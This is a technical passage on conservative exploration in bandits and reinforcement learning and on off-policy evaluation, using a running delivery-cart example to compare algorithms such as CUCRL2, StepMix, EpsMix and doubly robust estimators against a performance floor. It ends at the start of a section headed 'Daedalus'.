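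*A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that BudgetFirst saves too much because it doesn't account for how soon a good learner earns more than the floor requires. A two-stage method that saves only enough to cover the worst shortfall, as in the calculation above, and then explores freely has the best possible order of regret. This method requires the gap $\Delta$, which an owner rarely knows, so the paper also gives a version that uses lower confidence bounds, like Conservative UCB, and has the same order of regret.

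Yang and colleagues also reverse the argument to get a lower bound on regret. Any learner loses at least some multiple of $\sqrt{m}$ on the hardest problems of a given size, so it needs at least a certain amount of savings. Running the baseline often enough to save that amount adds regret. Every algorithm therefore has extra regret of the order of $C^2\Delta/\kappa(\kappa+\Delta)$ on at least one problem. Wu and colleagues had already proved a lower bound for bandits, but according to Yang and colleagues it applies only when $\Delta/(\kappa+\Delta)$ is at least 0.9. For the cart, this ratio is 0.77.

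Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended the idea to problems where the options change from round to round, such as advertisements for different visitors. They assume that an option's expected return is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights, so trying one option also gives the learner information about others. They proved that their algorithm runs the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it operates. In Wu and colleagues' bound, the extra term keeps growing, but only logarithmically. In simulations with 100 options, where the baseline was the tenth best, the algorithm never broke the floor. The same learner without a floor broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when the allowance was small. The safe learner also had much lower regret per round at the very start, when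 the unrestricted learner was trying very poor options. Over 40,000 rounds, the safe learner's regret per round converged towards that of the unrestricted learner.

Most of these results assume that the learner knows the baseline's value, which seems reasonable for a policy that has run for years. Not knowing it adds little to the penalty. When Conservative UCB has to estimate the baseline's value as it learns, the main constant in its penalty rises only from 6 to 7.

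Wu and colleagues found that checking the floor less often does not improve the worst-case guarantee, even if the floor applies only to the final total. In practice, checking less often helps because the learner can explore early and make up the loss later. In their experiments, a method that respected only the final total did very well on average regret but broke the floor in the early rounds. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) tests a compromise that enforces the floor at fixed checkpoints, and its budget goes negative between them. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the owner wants a floor. A company with a quarterly revenue target could accept that, but one that needs cash every week could not.

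### When actions change the state

If the cart runs continuously instead of in shifts, the budget is harder to build, because the baseline may collect less reward than usual just after a bad experiment. A single step is also too short to show how good a policy is, so the cart has to follow each policy for a while, and the learning algorithm must predict how much reward could be lost in that time.

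Garcelon and colleagues address both problems with an algorithm called CUCRL2. It extends an optimistic learner, UCRL2, that works in phases of varying length. To allow for the starting state, it uses the *span* of a policy, which measures how much the total reward can depend on where the policy starts. If a policy has a gain of $g$ per step and a span of $s$, its expected reward over $t$ steps lies between $tg - s$ and $tg + s$. Each phase of CUCRL2 then goes as follows:

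1. From all the data so far, including data from the baseline, the agent computes a range of plausible values for each reward and transition probability. Together, these ranges define a set of plausible MDPs.
2. It finds the policy with the highest gain in any plausible MDP. This is the optimistic policy that UCRL2 would run.
3. It computes the lowest gain that this policy could have in any plausible MDP, and the corresponding span.
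4. It adds up the guaranteed reward of all past phases and of the proposed one, and compares the total with the most that the baseline could have earned, less the permitted fraction.
5. If the total is high enough, it runs the optimistic policy for the phase. Otherwise, it runs the baseline.
6. The phase ends when the agent has doubled its number of trials of some action in some state, or when the phase is one step longer than the previous one.

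The limit on the length of a phase is what lets the agent bound its possible loss in advance. In outline, the check in step 4 is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left( T_j\, \underline{g}_j - \underline{s}_j \right) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) \left( g^{\pi_b} \sum_{j=1}^{k} T_j + s_b \right)$$

where $T_j$ is the length of phase $j$, $\underline{g}_j$ and $\underline{s}_j$ are the lowest plausible gain and the matching span of its policy, and $g^{\pi_b}$ and $s_b$ are the gain and span of the baseline. (Garcelon and colleagues' printed condition omits the factor $1-\alpha$ for past phases. This must be a slip, since the baseline could then never build any savings.)

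The agent subtracts a span from its budget in every phase, even when it runs the baseline. If the baseline has a gain of 0.60 parcels per step and a span of 3 parcels, a baseline phase of $n$ steps adds $0.06n - 3$ to the budget, which is negative unless the phase lasts more than 50 steps. If successive phases last 1, 2, 3 and more steps, the cart must run the baseline for about 5,000 steps before the budget becomes positive. The number of phases grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, and so does the total subtracted. In CUCRL2's bound, the time spent on the baseline can therefore grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, whereas in a bandit it levels off or grows logarithmically.

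This does not worsen the overall growth rate, because UCRL2's own regret also grows as $\sqrt{T}$, but the constants can be much worse. The bound for CUCRL2 depends on the longest expected time that *any* policy takes to get between two states, even an aimless one, while UCRL2's bound depends only on the time that the quickest policy takes. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this. If the cart starts each shift in the same state, the difficulty disappears, and they prove that the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

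CUCRL2 and UCRL2 were compared on a simulated stock room with space for six items, where a manager decides each month how many to order. Over 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the floor at any of the allowances tested, while UCRL2 often broke it at the tighter allowances during the first 15,000 steps. The baseline was already good, with a gain of 0.565 against a best possible 0.603, so following it for a long time lost little reward. In these experiments, CUCRL2 also re-evaluated its old policies with new data in each phase. This gives a better estimate of the budget, but the regret proof does not cover it.

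### A floor in every episode

If every episode has to meet the floor, surplus reward from earlier episodes can't make up for a shortfall, so Li and colleagues have the learner explore only a little within each episode. Their algorithm, StepMix, computes an optimistic policy, then builds a series of candidates that switch from the baseline to the optimistic policy at different steps. For a 20-step shift, one candidate follows the baseline throughout, another follows it for 19 steps and the optimistic policy for the last one, and so on to a candidate that follows the optimistic policy from the start.

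The last steps are the safest place to begin exploring. If the cart does something useless at step 20, it loses at most one parcel, or 0.05 of return, which is within the allowance of 0.06. Once the cart has estimated the baseline's value accurately enough, it can try any action there. As it learns more about the later steps, it can switch away from the baseline earlier and still stay within the allowance.

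StepMix computes a lower confidence bound for each candidate and finds the earliest switch that still meets the floor. It then goes slightly further, by mixing this candidate with the next more adventurous one. Suppose that switching after step 8 has a lower bound of 0.55, and switching after step 7 has a lower bound of 0.53. StepMix gives the adventurous candidate the weight

$$w = \frac{0.55 - 0.54}{0.55 - 0.53} = 0.5$$

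The two candidates differ only at step 8, so the cart uses the baseline's action there half the time and the optimistic action the other half. Because only one step differs, the lower bound for the mixture is the average of the two bounds, 0.54. If no candidate, including the baseline, has a high enough lower bound, StepMix runs the baseline to collect more data.

EpsMix, a simpler algorithm by the same group, randomly picks either the optimistic policy or the baseline at the start of each episode and runs it for the whole episode. It sets the probabilities so that the weighted average of the two policies' lower bounds equals the floor. Suppose the baseline's lower bound is 0.60 and the optimistic policy's is 0 because nothing is known about it. The cart then runs the optimistic policy with probability 0.1, since 0.9 × 0.60 equals the floor of 0.54.

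EpsMix may run a policy worth 0 in a tenth of all shifts, which a floor in every episode seemed to rule out. It meets the floor only because the coin toss counts as part of the policy, which raises doubts about what such a floor means. Over 100 shifts, the owner would see about 90 normal shifts and 10 terrible ones. A learner with a budget produces the same result if it builds up that budget for nine shifts and explores on the tenth.

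In one respect, EpsMix is even less safe than the budget scheme, because it does not build up a surplus before it tries the optimistic policy. If that policy is worth 0, there is a 10% chance that the first shift delivers nothing. There is also a 26% chance that two or more of the first ten shifts use the optimistic policy, and their total expected return is then at most 4.8, when the floor requires 5.4. A budget learner avoids this with high probability because it counts the policies it actually runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that EpsMix is less conservative than StepMix, since the policy it selects may be below the floor. StepMix also relies on chance, but it randomizes only one action per episode.

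### What the stricter floor costs

Li and colleagues' bounds use a learner that faces $S$ states and $A$ actions over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1, so for the cart one unit is one parcel, the gap $\Delta$ is 4 and the allowance $\kappa$ is 1.2. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of StepMix is at most

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3S^2A + H^3SA\,\Delta\left(\frac{1}{\kappa^2} + \frac{S}{\kappa}\right)$$

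and EpsMix has the same guarantee. Only the first term grows with the number of episodes, and it matches the best possible rate for a learner with no floor at all. Yang and colleagues' lower bound for this setting, which uses the more lenient floor on the running total, is of the order of

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} + \frac{H^3SA\,\Delta}{\kappa(\kappa+\Delta)}$$

Li and colleagues write that their extra term matches the one in the lower bound "up to a constant", but this is too generous. The ratio of the $1/\kappa^2$ term to the lower bound's extra term is

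$$\frac{\kappa + \Delta}{\kappa} = 1 + \frac{\Delta}{\kappa}$$

which is about 4.3 for the cart. If the owner raised the floor from 0.54 to 0.594, it would be about 34, and it grows without limit as the floor approaches the baseline. Their comparison table also leaves out the $S/\kappa$ term. Even for the simple cart with only three states, this term is 3.6 times as large as the $1/\kappa^2$ term, and including it brings the ratio to about 20. Some of this difference may be unavoidable, because the lower bound is for an easier problem and nobody has shown in these papers that a floor in every episode can be as cheap.

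The main claim still holds, since none of the extra terms grows with $K$. But a fixed loss can still be too large for an owner to accept. Ignoring constants, the last term of StepMix's bound for the three-state cart is about 613,000 parcels, and the $\sqrt{K}$ term does not exceed it until nearly 8 million shifts have passed. Such bounds cover the hardest problem of a given size, so the cart would probably do far better.

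Earlier algorithms pay in a worse way. Li and colleagues compare StepMix with two methods for CMDPs that also start from a safe baseline and keep every episode within its limit. They give the regret of these methods, again up to constants and logarithms, as

$$\text{OptPess-LP: } \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{H^6S^3AK} \qquad\qquad \text{DOPE: } \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{H^6S^2AK}$$

In the bounds for OptPess-LP and DOPE, the allowance scales the term that grows, so halving the allowance doubles the bound however long the cart works. For the three-state cart, these bounds are about 220 and 130 times as large as StepMix's leading term. OptPess-LP and DOPE solve a more general problem, though, because they can handle any cost limit, including limits on costs unrelated to the reward.

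The experiments agree with this ranking but are tiny. On random problems with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix and EpsMix both found the optimal policy without falling below the floor, and EpsMix was slightly faster. An optimistic learner with no floor constraint fell below it in early episodes. On problems with four states and two actions, DOPE was the first to leave the baseline, but it explored inefficiently and had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP stayed safe but learned nothing useful because it never left the baseline, so zero violations alone don't show that a method works well.

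Li and colleagues also consider an owner who has recordings of safe behaviour but no explicit baseline policy. StepMix can first learn a baseline from these recordings, and doing so made little difference in tests with 5,000 and 8,000 recorded episodes. The theory requires far more recordings. The number grows as $H^5SA$ divided by the square of half the allowance, which for the three-state cart is about 53 million shifts, ignoring constant factors.

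### Continuous problems

All of these MDP methods estimate separate transition probabilities for each state and action, which is impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) presents COPTIMIST, which applies the budget idea to a space of policies and needs no transition model. It estimates each policy's return by reweighting recorded trajectories, a technique called importance sampling. In each episode, it picks the policy with the highest upper bound on its return, then adds up the lower bounds for all policies so far, including the new one. If the sum is below the floor, it runs the baseline instead.

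In the best case, the algorithm's regret grows as $\sqrt{K}$, with an extra term that depends on the gap and the allowance in the same way as Yang and colleagues' lower bound. This requires every policy under consideration to produce trajectories reasonably similar to those of the policies already run, because otherwise the old data provide almost no information about the new policy.

On a small grid, neither COPTIMIST nor the episodic version of CUCRL2 broke the floor. CUCRL2 had lower regret, as one would expect where it is feasible to build a model. COPTIMIST also never broke the floor on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, and it learned almost as well as the version without a floor. However, the floor in this test allowed a loss of half the baseline's return. The theoretical confidence intervals were also so wide that Daoudi and colleagues capped their width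 at 20, when the baseline's return was 17. With other caps, the algorithm still found the optimal solution but needed more than 5,000 iterations. No proof covers the capped intervals, so the lack of violations on MountainCar is an observation about one task.

For neural networks, Daoudi and colleagues keep the same structure but replace the estimator. They train several value estimates on different samples of the data and use the disagreement between them to judge how low the return might be. On two simulated robots, a cheetah and a hopper, the agent stayed above the floor most of the time, but this required an artificially strict floor because the estimates tended to be too high. The agents sometimes learned faster than without a floor, perhaps because a good baseline collects useful data. With only three runs per task, the evidence for this speedup is weak.

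### When the baseline is too close to the floor

The calculation that safety adds a fixed amount of regret depends on the allowance staying the same however long the learner runs. With a floor of 0.594, the allowance is only 0.006, and the bandit cart with 25 policies would need about 5,000 baseline shifts instead of 400. Its extra regret would rise from 80 to about 1,000.

If the allowance shrinks as the planned run gets longer, the loss caused by the performance floor is no longer fixed. Suppose the cart will work 10,000 shifts and the owner accepts a loss of only one part in 10,000. Running the baseline throughout would build up a total allowance of 0.6, enough to cover a single shift that earns nothing. Wu and colleagues call this case trivially hard. The learner can explore only a constant amount, no matter how long it runs.

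When the floor applies in every episode, the learner also has to show that the baseline is above the floor before it can deviate. If the standard deviation of a shift's return is 0.20, an average over 43 shifts is accurate to within 0.06 with 95% confidence. Accuracy to within 0.006 takes about 4,300 shifts, because the number grows with the inverse square of the allowance. Even then, EpsMix could run an unknown policy in only 1% of shifts. If the baseline is exactly at the floor, EpsMix cannot run an unknown policy at all.

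A small allowance does less damage when the baseline is already nearly optimal and most of the alternatives are clearly bad. Wu and colleagues' penalty is small in this case, since the learner soon discards the bad options and loses little while it runs the baseline. If the baseline is optimal, COPTIMIST with a small allowance will probably never leave it, and nothing is lost. A small allowance does the most damage when the baseline is mediocre and its owner cannot tolerate anything worse, because that owner has the most to gain from exploration but can do very little of it on the live system.

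## Estimating an untried policy from existing data

An owner who can risk little exploration on the live system may still have thousands of recorded shifts. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records to estimate the performance of a candidate policy that has never run. This works because the *behaviour policy*, which produced the data, sometimes took the same actions the candidate would have taken. Those trajectories show how the candidate would have done, if each counts in proportion to how often the candidate would have produced it.

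### Reweighting trajectories

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

$$p(\tau \mid \pi) = p(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose that the baseline $\pi_b$ produced the data and the owner wants to judge a candidate $\pi_c$. Nobody knows the environment's part of the product, but it is the same for both policies and cancels when one probability is divided by the other. This leaves the *importance weight*, which depends only on the two policies:

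$$w(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau \mid \pi_c)}{p(\tau \mid \pi_b)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_c(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

*Importance sampling* multiplies each recorded return by its weight and averages the results. The expected value of this average is the candidate's performance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[w(\tau) R(\tau)\right] = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid \pi_b)\, \frac{p(\tau \mid \pi_c)}{p(\tau \mid \pi_b)}\, R(\tau) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid \pi_c)\, R(\tau) = \rho(\pi_c)$$

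The estimate is therefore unbiased for any number of trajectories. The cancellation requires $p(\tau \mid \pi_b)$ to be positive wherever $p(\tau \mid \pi_c)$ is, so the baseline must give some probability to every action that the candidate might take (the *support condition*). If this condition fails, the estimate is too low, because trajectories that the baseline can never produce contribute nothing to it (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*). This error is on the safe side when the owner compares the estimate with a floor, because it makes the candidate less likely to pass.

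### Why the estimate is noisy

Suppose a shift consists of ten choices between two aisles. Each trip down the left aisle adds 0.085 to the return, and each trip down the right adds 0.035. The baseline picks each aisle half the time, so its performance is 0.60. A candidate that goes left 90% of the time has a performance of 0.80, but the owner doesn't know this.

Each left turn in the record multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each right turn multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average weight is 1, as it must be, but the average *squared* weight per step is

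$$0.5 \times 1.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 1.64$$

and over ten steps it is $1.64^{10}$, or about 141. Most of this comes from a single kind of shift. The candidate goes left all ten times in 35% of its shifts, but the baseline does so only once in 1,024, and such a shift has a weight of 357. A record of 100 shifts has a 91% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimate is usually far too low. If the record contains one, that shift alone adds 3 to the estimate, when no return can exceed 1.

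A candidate that goes left 60% of the time has weights of only 1.2 and 0.8 per step. Its average squared weight is 1.04 per step and about 1.5 after ten steps. It is also a much smaller improvement, worth 0.65.

Suppose the owner approves a candidate when its estimate minus 1.645 standard errors is above the floor of 0.54. The 60/40 candidate would typically pass after about 70 recorded shifts, and the 90/10 candidate after about 4,000. Data from one policy therefore make it easiest to approve policies very similar to it, even when a very different one would be much better. Cohen and colleagues collect data with several policies because they see this bias as an obstacle to fast improvement.

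The variance of the weights grows quickly as episodes get longer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates it exactly for a small simulated problem, where it is 2.8 for episodes of 4 steps, 256 for 16 steps and 5.8 billion for 64 steps. The survey's estimates from 100,000 simulated episodes incorrectly showed a lower variance for 64 steps than for 32, because the trajectories with enormous weights were too rare to turn up. A small spread among the recorded weights is therefore poor evidence that an estimate is accurate.

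With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the variance can be infinite even when the support condition holds. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes that this can happen with ordinary Gaussian policies. If two such policies have the same average action, it happens when the variance of the candidate's noise is at least twice the baseline's.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, work out how similar a candidate must be to the existing policy to avoid this growth. The largest ratio of the candidate's action probabilities to the existing policy's can exceed 1 only by an amount on the order of $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. In a 20-step shift, no action can become more than about 5% likelier, so a probability of 0.50 could rise only to about 0.525.

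### Three lower bounds

An estimate of 0.60 does not show that a candidate's performance is above 0.54 if the estimate could easily be off by 0.30. The owner needs a lower bound that exceeds the true performance with probability at most $\delta$. Thomas and colleagues compare three methods of computing such a bound from the weighted returns $X_i = w(\tau_i) R(\tau_i)$, which they treat as $n$ independent samples with mean $\rho(\pi_c)$. All three methods need trajectories that were not used to choose the candidate, since otherwise the candidate may look good only because it fits chance patterns in the data.

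**A concentration inequality.** This method first cuts every weighted return down to a threshold $c$, so that $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$. The bound is then

$$\bar{Y} - s_Y \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c \ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where $\bar{Y}$ and $s_Y$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $Y_i$. Cutting down large values can only lower the mean, so it can't make a lower bound invalid. A high threshold makes the last term large, and a low one throws away much of the candidate's return. Thomas and colleagues choose $c$ on a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. The method assumes that the $X_i$ are independent and never negative, but nothing about the shape of their distribution. The price is a very cautious bound. For the 90/10 candidate and $\delta = 0.05$, it would typically take about 27,000 shifts to reach the floor.

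**Student's t-test.** The bound is $\bar{X} - t\, s_X / \sqrt{n}$, where $t$ comes from the t distribution and is close to 1.645 for large $n$ and $\delta = 0.05$. It assumes the *average* of the weighted returns has a normal distribution. The average approaches one as $n$ grows if the variance is finite, but this can take a very large $n$ when a few weights dominate.

The **bootstrap** draws 2,000 new samples from the recorded $X_i$, with replacement, and calculates the mean of each. The bound is a low percentile of those means, after corrections for bias and skew. The method assumes that the recorded data resemble the true distribution, so the bound cannot account for kinds of trajectory missing from them.

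Thomas and colleagues tested the methods on a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail like that of weighted returns. They drew between 20 and 2,000 values, computed a 95% lower bound on the mean, and repeated this 100,000 times for each method. The bound should exceed the true mean in at most 5% of trials. The bound from the concentration inequality never did. The t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed around 5% at all sample sizes.

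The gamma distribution is a mild test, though, because its skewness (a measure of asymmetry) is 1.4, while the ten-step weights for the 90/10 candidate have a skewness of 27. Large rare values usually make a lower bound too low, so on such data the t-test is more likely to reject good policies than to accept bad ones.

Rare *low* returns have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, the owner counts a crash as −1,000 parcels, and the policy crashes in 1% of its shifts. If it delivers 16 parcels in the rest, its true performance on the rescaled range is 0.986. Even if the owner evaluates this policy from its own shifts, so that every weight is 1, a record of 100 shifts without a crash gives a t-test lower bound of about 0.995, which is above the true performance. The chance of such a record is about 37%, so the t-test's error rate is about 37% instead of 5%. The concentration inequality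 gives a lower bound of about 0.91 for the same record, because it allows for returns that have not yet occurred.

### Estimators with less variance

**Per-step importance sampling** multiplies the reward at step $t$ only by the ratios up to step $t$, because later actions cannot affect that reward. The estimate remains unbiased, and in the two-aisle example the variance of a single shift's estimate falls from about 100 to 9. Rewards late in the episode are still multiplied by almost all the ratios, so the variance still grows exponentially.

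**Weighted importance sampling** divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trajectories. The estimate stays within the range of recorded returns, and its variance is usually much lower. However, it is biased towards the behaviour policy's performance. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which averages 0.60 whatever the candidate is. If the candidate goes left only 10% of the time, its true performance is 0.40, which is below the floor, but the biased estimate does not show this. The bias disappears as data accumulate.

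**Model-based estimates** do not use weights. The computer fits the transition probabilities and rewards to the data, then calculates how much reward the candidate policy would collect in the fitted model. This is the better approach for the two aisles, because a few trips down each provide all the data the model needs. In a large problem, the model has to generalise to situations that are not in the data, and it may have the wrong form. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from data. Using a lower bound that ignores this bias could mean approving a bad policy with high confidence.

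Instead of a full model, one can fit a *value function* $\hat{Q}(s, a)$, which predicts the remaining return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the candidate from then on. The usual method repeats a regression, using each round's predictions to compute the next round's targets. Jiang and Xie stress that this can diverge even with infinite data and a family of functions that contains the true value function. Their guarantees also require *Bellman completeness*, which means the family contains the correct target for every function in it. A richer family can violate this assumption even when a simpler one satisfies it, so adding flexibility does not reliably fix the problem.

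**Doubly robust estimates** start from the value function's prediction and use importance weights only to correct its errors. Without discounting, Jiang and Li's estimator works backwards from the end of the episode, starting with $D_{T+1} = 0$:

$$D_t = \hat{V}(s_t) + w_t \left( r_t + D_{t+1} - \hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) \right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the ratio of action probabilities at step $t$, and $\hat{V}(s_t)$ is the average of $\hat{Q}(s_t, a)$ over the candidate's choices. In an example with a single choice of aisle, the rewards are 0.85 for left and 0.35 for right, but the value function predicts 0.80 and 0.40. The predicted value of the 90/10 candidate is therefore 0.76. A recorded left turn corrects this to 0.76 + 1.8 × 0.05 = 0.85, and a right turn to 0.76 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.75. The average of these estimates is 0.80, the candidate's true value. Plain importance sampling has the same average,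 but its two possible estimates, 1.53 and 0.07, are much further apart.

A doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the value function or the action probabilities are correct. The value function must come from separate data. Jiang and Li prove that a good value function removes the variance caused by the behaviour policy's choice of actions. Random rewards and transitions still contribute variance, multiplied by the squared importance weights, so long episodes remain difficult.

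The survey for economists compares these approaches on a simulated one-step problem with 1,000 records, over 20 runs. When the model had the right form, the typical (root mean squared) error was 0.056 for the model-based estimate, 0.065 for the doubly robust one and 0.099 for importance sampling. Removing one relevant term from the model raised the model-based error to 0.093 and the doubly robust error to only 0.076. Most of the model-based error was then bias, which more data would not remove.

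### Long episodes

**Marginalised importance sampling** avoids multiplying ratios across steps. It weights each reward by the ratio for the current action times a second ratio, which is how often the candidate would be in that state at that step relative to the policy that collected the data. The agent can estimate the second ratio by following the candidate's choices forward through the recorded transitions. In the two-aisle example, the situation is the same at every step, so only the action ratio remains, and the variance falls from 9 with per-step weights to about 0.05. In general, the squared error grows only polynomially with the length of the episode, according to the survey for economists.

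This requires a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next, and it requires the two policies to visit similar states. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, call a related method, which uses long-run visit frequencies, "not a free cure" for this reason. They add that the method estimates only long-run averages, so it could not give the probability that the cart's battery dies within a shift.

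*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) shows that when the agent cannot see the full state, the number of recorded episodes needed can grow exponentially with episode length. In its example, the agent's first move puts it in one of two corridors that look identical, and passing through a gate moves it to a known one. The candidate policy never uses a gate, so its final reward depends on where the first move led. The behaviour policy usually passes through a gate eventually, and after that its final reward no longer shows where the first move led. It gives every action a probability of at least 1/6 and visits both corridors often. Even so, for a 90% chance of a reasonably accurate answer, the best possible estimator needs 43 recorded episodes when episodes have 4 steps and 143,982 when they have 24. Seven episodes of running the candidate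 itself would be enough at either length. The example is a worst case, but Jajoo's proof rules out a general method that avoids the exponential growth under these conditions.

*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) found that per-step importance sampling and doubly robust estimation were also unreliable on simulated robots, even though the policy that collected the data took 90% of its actions from the candidate and only 10% at random. This is unsurprising if the candidate is deterministic, because only about one trajectory in 38,000 gets through 100 steps without a random action.

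One response is to evaluate only modest changes. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026), like related work, considers only policies "adjacent" to the existing one. This suits an owner who is content with small steps, but the bias towards near copies of the existing policy remains.

Another response is to choose the behaviour policy for the quality of its data. Suppose a candidate takes action A 90% of the time, for a reward of 0.2, and action B otherwise, for a reward of 1, so that its performance is 0.28. A behaviour policy that takes A 64.3% of the time gives a weighted reward of 0.28 on every trial, so one trial would be enough to measure the candidate's performance. One trial of the candidate itself would give either 0.2 or 1. Calculating these probabilities requires knowing the rewards, so in practice they have to be based on estimates. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025)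 and *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) develop this idea for longer problems. On a live system, the behaviour policy would also have to meet the performance floor, which low variance does not ensure.

### What better estimation cannot repair

All these methods assume that the environment behaves the same way when the candidate policy runs as it did when the data were recorded. If the environment changes, its part of the trajectory probability no longer cancels, and a model fitted to the old data describes the warehouse as it used to be. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are then only approximate. They mention that advertisers often retrain their policies every day because their customers' behaviour shifts.

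Importance weights also require the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions. If the log records that the baseline went left 45% of the time when the real figure is 50%, the estimate for the 90/10 candidate averages 1.9 instead of 0.80. One can estimate missing probabilities from the data or use a method that does not need them, but neither helps if the reasons for the choices are also missing. For example, if a human dispatcher sends the cart left only when that aisle is clear, and the log does not record obstructions, the left aisle will look better than it is.

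The survey for economists gives an example with simulated home visits, where families in greater need received more visits. Regressing outcomes on the number of visits without accounting for need made visits appear harmful, so the resulting policy was to make none. That policy achieved 81% of the best possible result, while always visiting would have achieved 94%. Accounting for the families' needs solves the problem, but only if those needs were recorded.

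Finally, no estimator can determine what an untried action does. Suppose a candidate would enter a never-visited aisle in 30% of its shifts and has an average return of 0.80 in the rest. Its overall average return could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.86, and more data from the same baseline will not narrow that range. The owner could still approve the candidate, because even the worst case is above 0.54. Assuming that similar actions have similar results can narrow the range, if the assumption is true. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the missing data as ordinary noise, because reducing large weights makes the estimate look stable without supplying the missing information.

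If the baseline never randomises, every alternative action is in this position, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes for deterministic logs. According to Jiang and Xie, companies that evaluate one-step decisions this way often add a small amount of random choice to make their data usable. In the earlier example, the cart's floor allowed only about 2% random actions. With two actions available, the one the baseline avoids then has a probability of 1%. A candidate that always takes that action gets a weight of 100 after one such step and 10,000 after two.

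## Guaranteeing improvement by testing each policy before use

The cart's owner can use a lower bound on a candidate policy's performance to approve or reject it, but still needs a way to find good candidates. The search must leave some data unused, because the bound is valid only if it is computed from trajectories that played no part in choosing the candidate.

### One search and one test

Thomas and colleagues designed a procedure, *high-confidence policy improvement*, that keeps the search and the test apart:

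1. The owner chooses a performance floor $\rho_-$ and an error rate $\delta$, such as 0.54 and 0.05.
2. The program searches for one candidate policy using a fifth of the recorded trajectories.
3. It computes a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the other four fifths.
4. If the bound reaches the floor, the program returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found" and the owner keeps the existing policy.

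The search takes the coming test into account. For each policy $\pi$, the program uses the training data to estimate the policy's performance, $g(\pi)$, and to predict the lower bound $L(\pi)$ that the test would produce. It then looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$f(\pi) = \begin{cases} g(\pi) & \text{if } L(\pi) \ge \rho_- \\ L(\pi) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the two-aisle example, the 90/10 candidate needs about 4,000 test shifts to pass a t-test, and the 60/40 candidate needs only about 70. If the cart has only 100 recorded shifts, 80 of them for the test, a good search will propose something close to the 60/40 policy, although the 90/10 policy is worth much more. With 5,000 recorded shifts, the search can propose the 90/10 policy.

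Thomas and colleagues call a learning algorithm *safe* if the probability that it proposes a policy with performance below the floor is at most $\delta$. The algorithm may assume only that the environment is an MDP, possibly a partially observable one, and the guarantee must hold however the user tunes the algorithm. A *semi-safe* algorithm would be safe except that it also makes a false but reasonable assumption. The procedure is safe when it uses the concentration inequality and semi-safe when it uses the t-test or the bootstrap.

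This definition limits how often the algorithm returns a bad policy, but not what share of the policies it returns are bad. Suppose the owner sets the floor at 0.90 when the best possible policy is worth 0.80. A safe algorithm will return "No Solution Found" at least 95% of the time, but any policy it returns will be below the floor. An owner who receives a policy therefore can't conclude that it has a 95% chance of being good enough. An algorithm that never returns a policy is also safe, so one has to check how often a safe algorithm finds improvements.

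### Many candidates on the same data

Suppose the program instead tested two bad candidates on the same data and returned either one that passed. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. With 20 bad candidates, the chance could reach 64% if the tests were independent, and in principle 100% if they were not. This is the *multiple comparisons problem*, and it is severe here because a search may compare thousands of policies.

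The split solves the problem because the program tests only one candidate, using data that played no part in choosing it. The error rate therefore holds even if the search was poor. However, the guarantee covers only one test. It no longer holds if an owner gets "No Solution Found" and tries again with a new random split of the same data, because that means testing several candidates on shared data.

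A poor search still wastes data. With few training trajectories, the program tends to find a policy that looks excellent on those trajectories and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this overfitting by searching only among mixed policies,

$$\mu(a \mid s) = \alpha\, \pi(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\, \pi_0(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and $\alpha$ limits how far the candidate can move from it. If $\pi_0$ takes an action with probability 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the candidate's probability for that action must lie between 0.2 and 0.7. The program picks $\alpha$ by cross-validation: it repeatedly optimises a policy on part of the training data and scores it on the rest.

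### Daedalus

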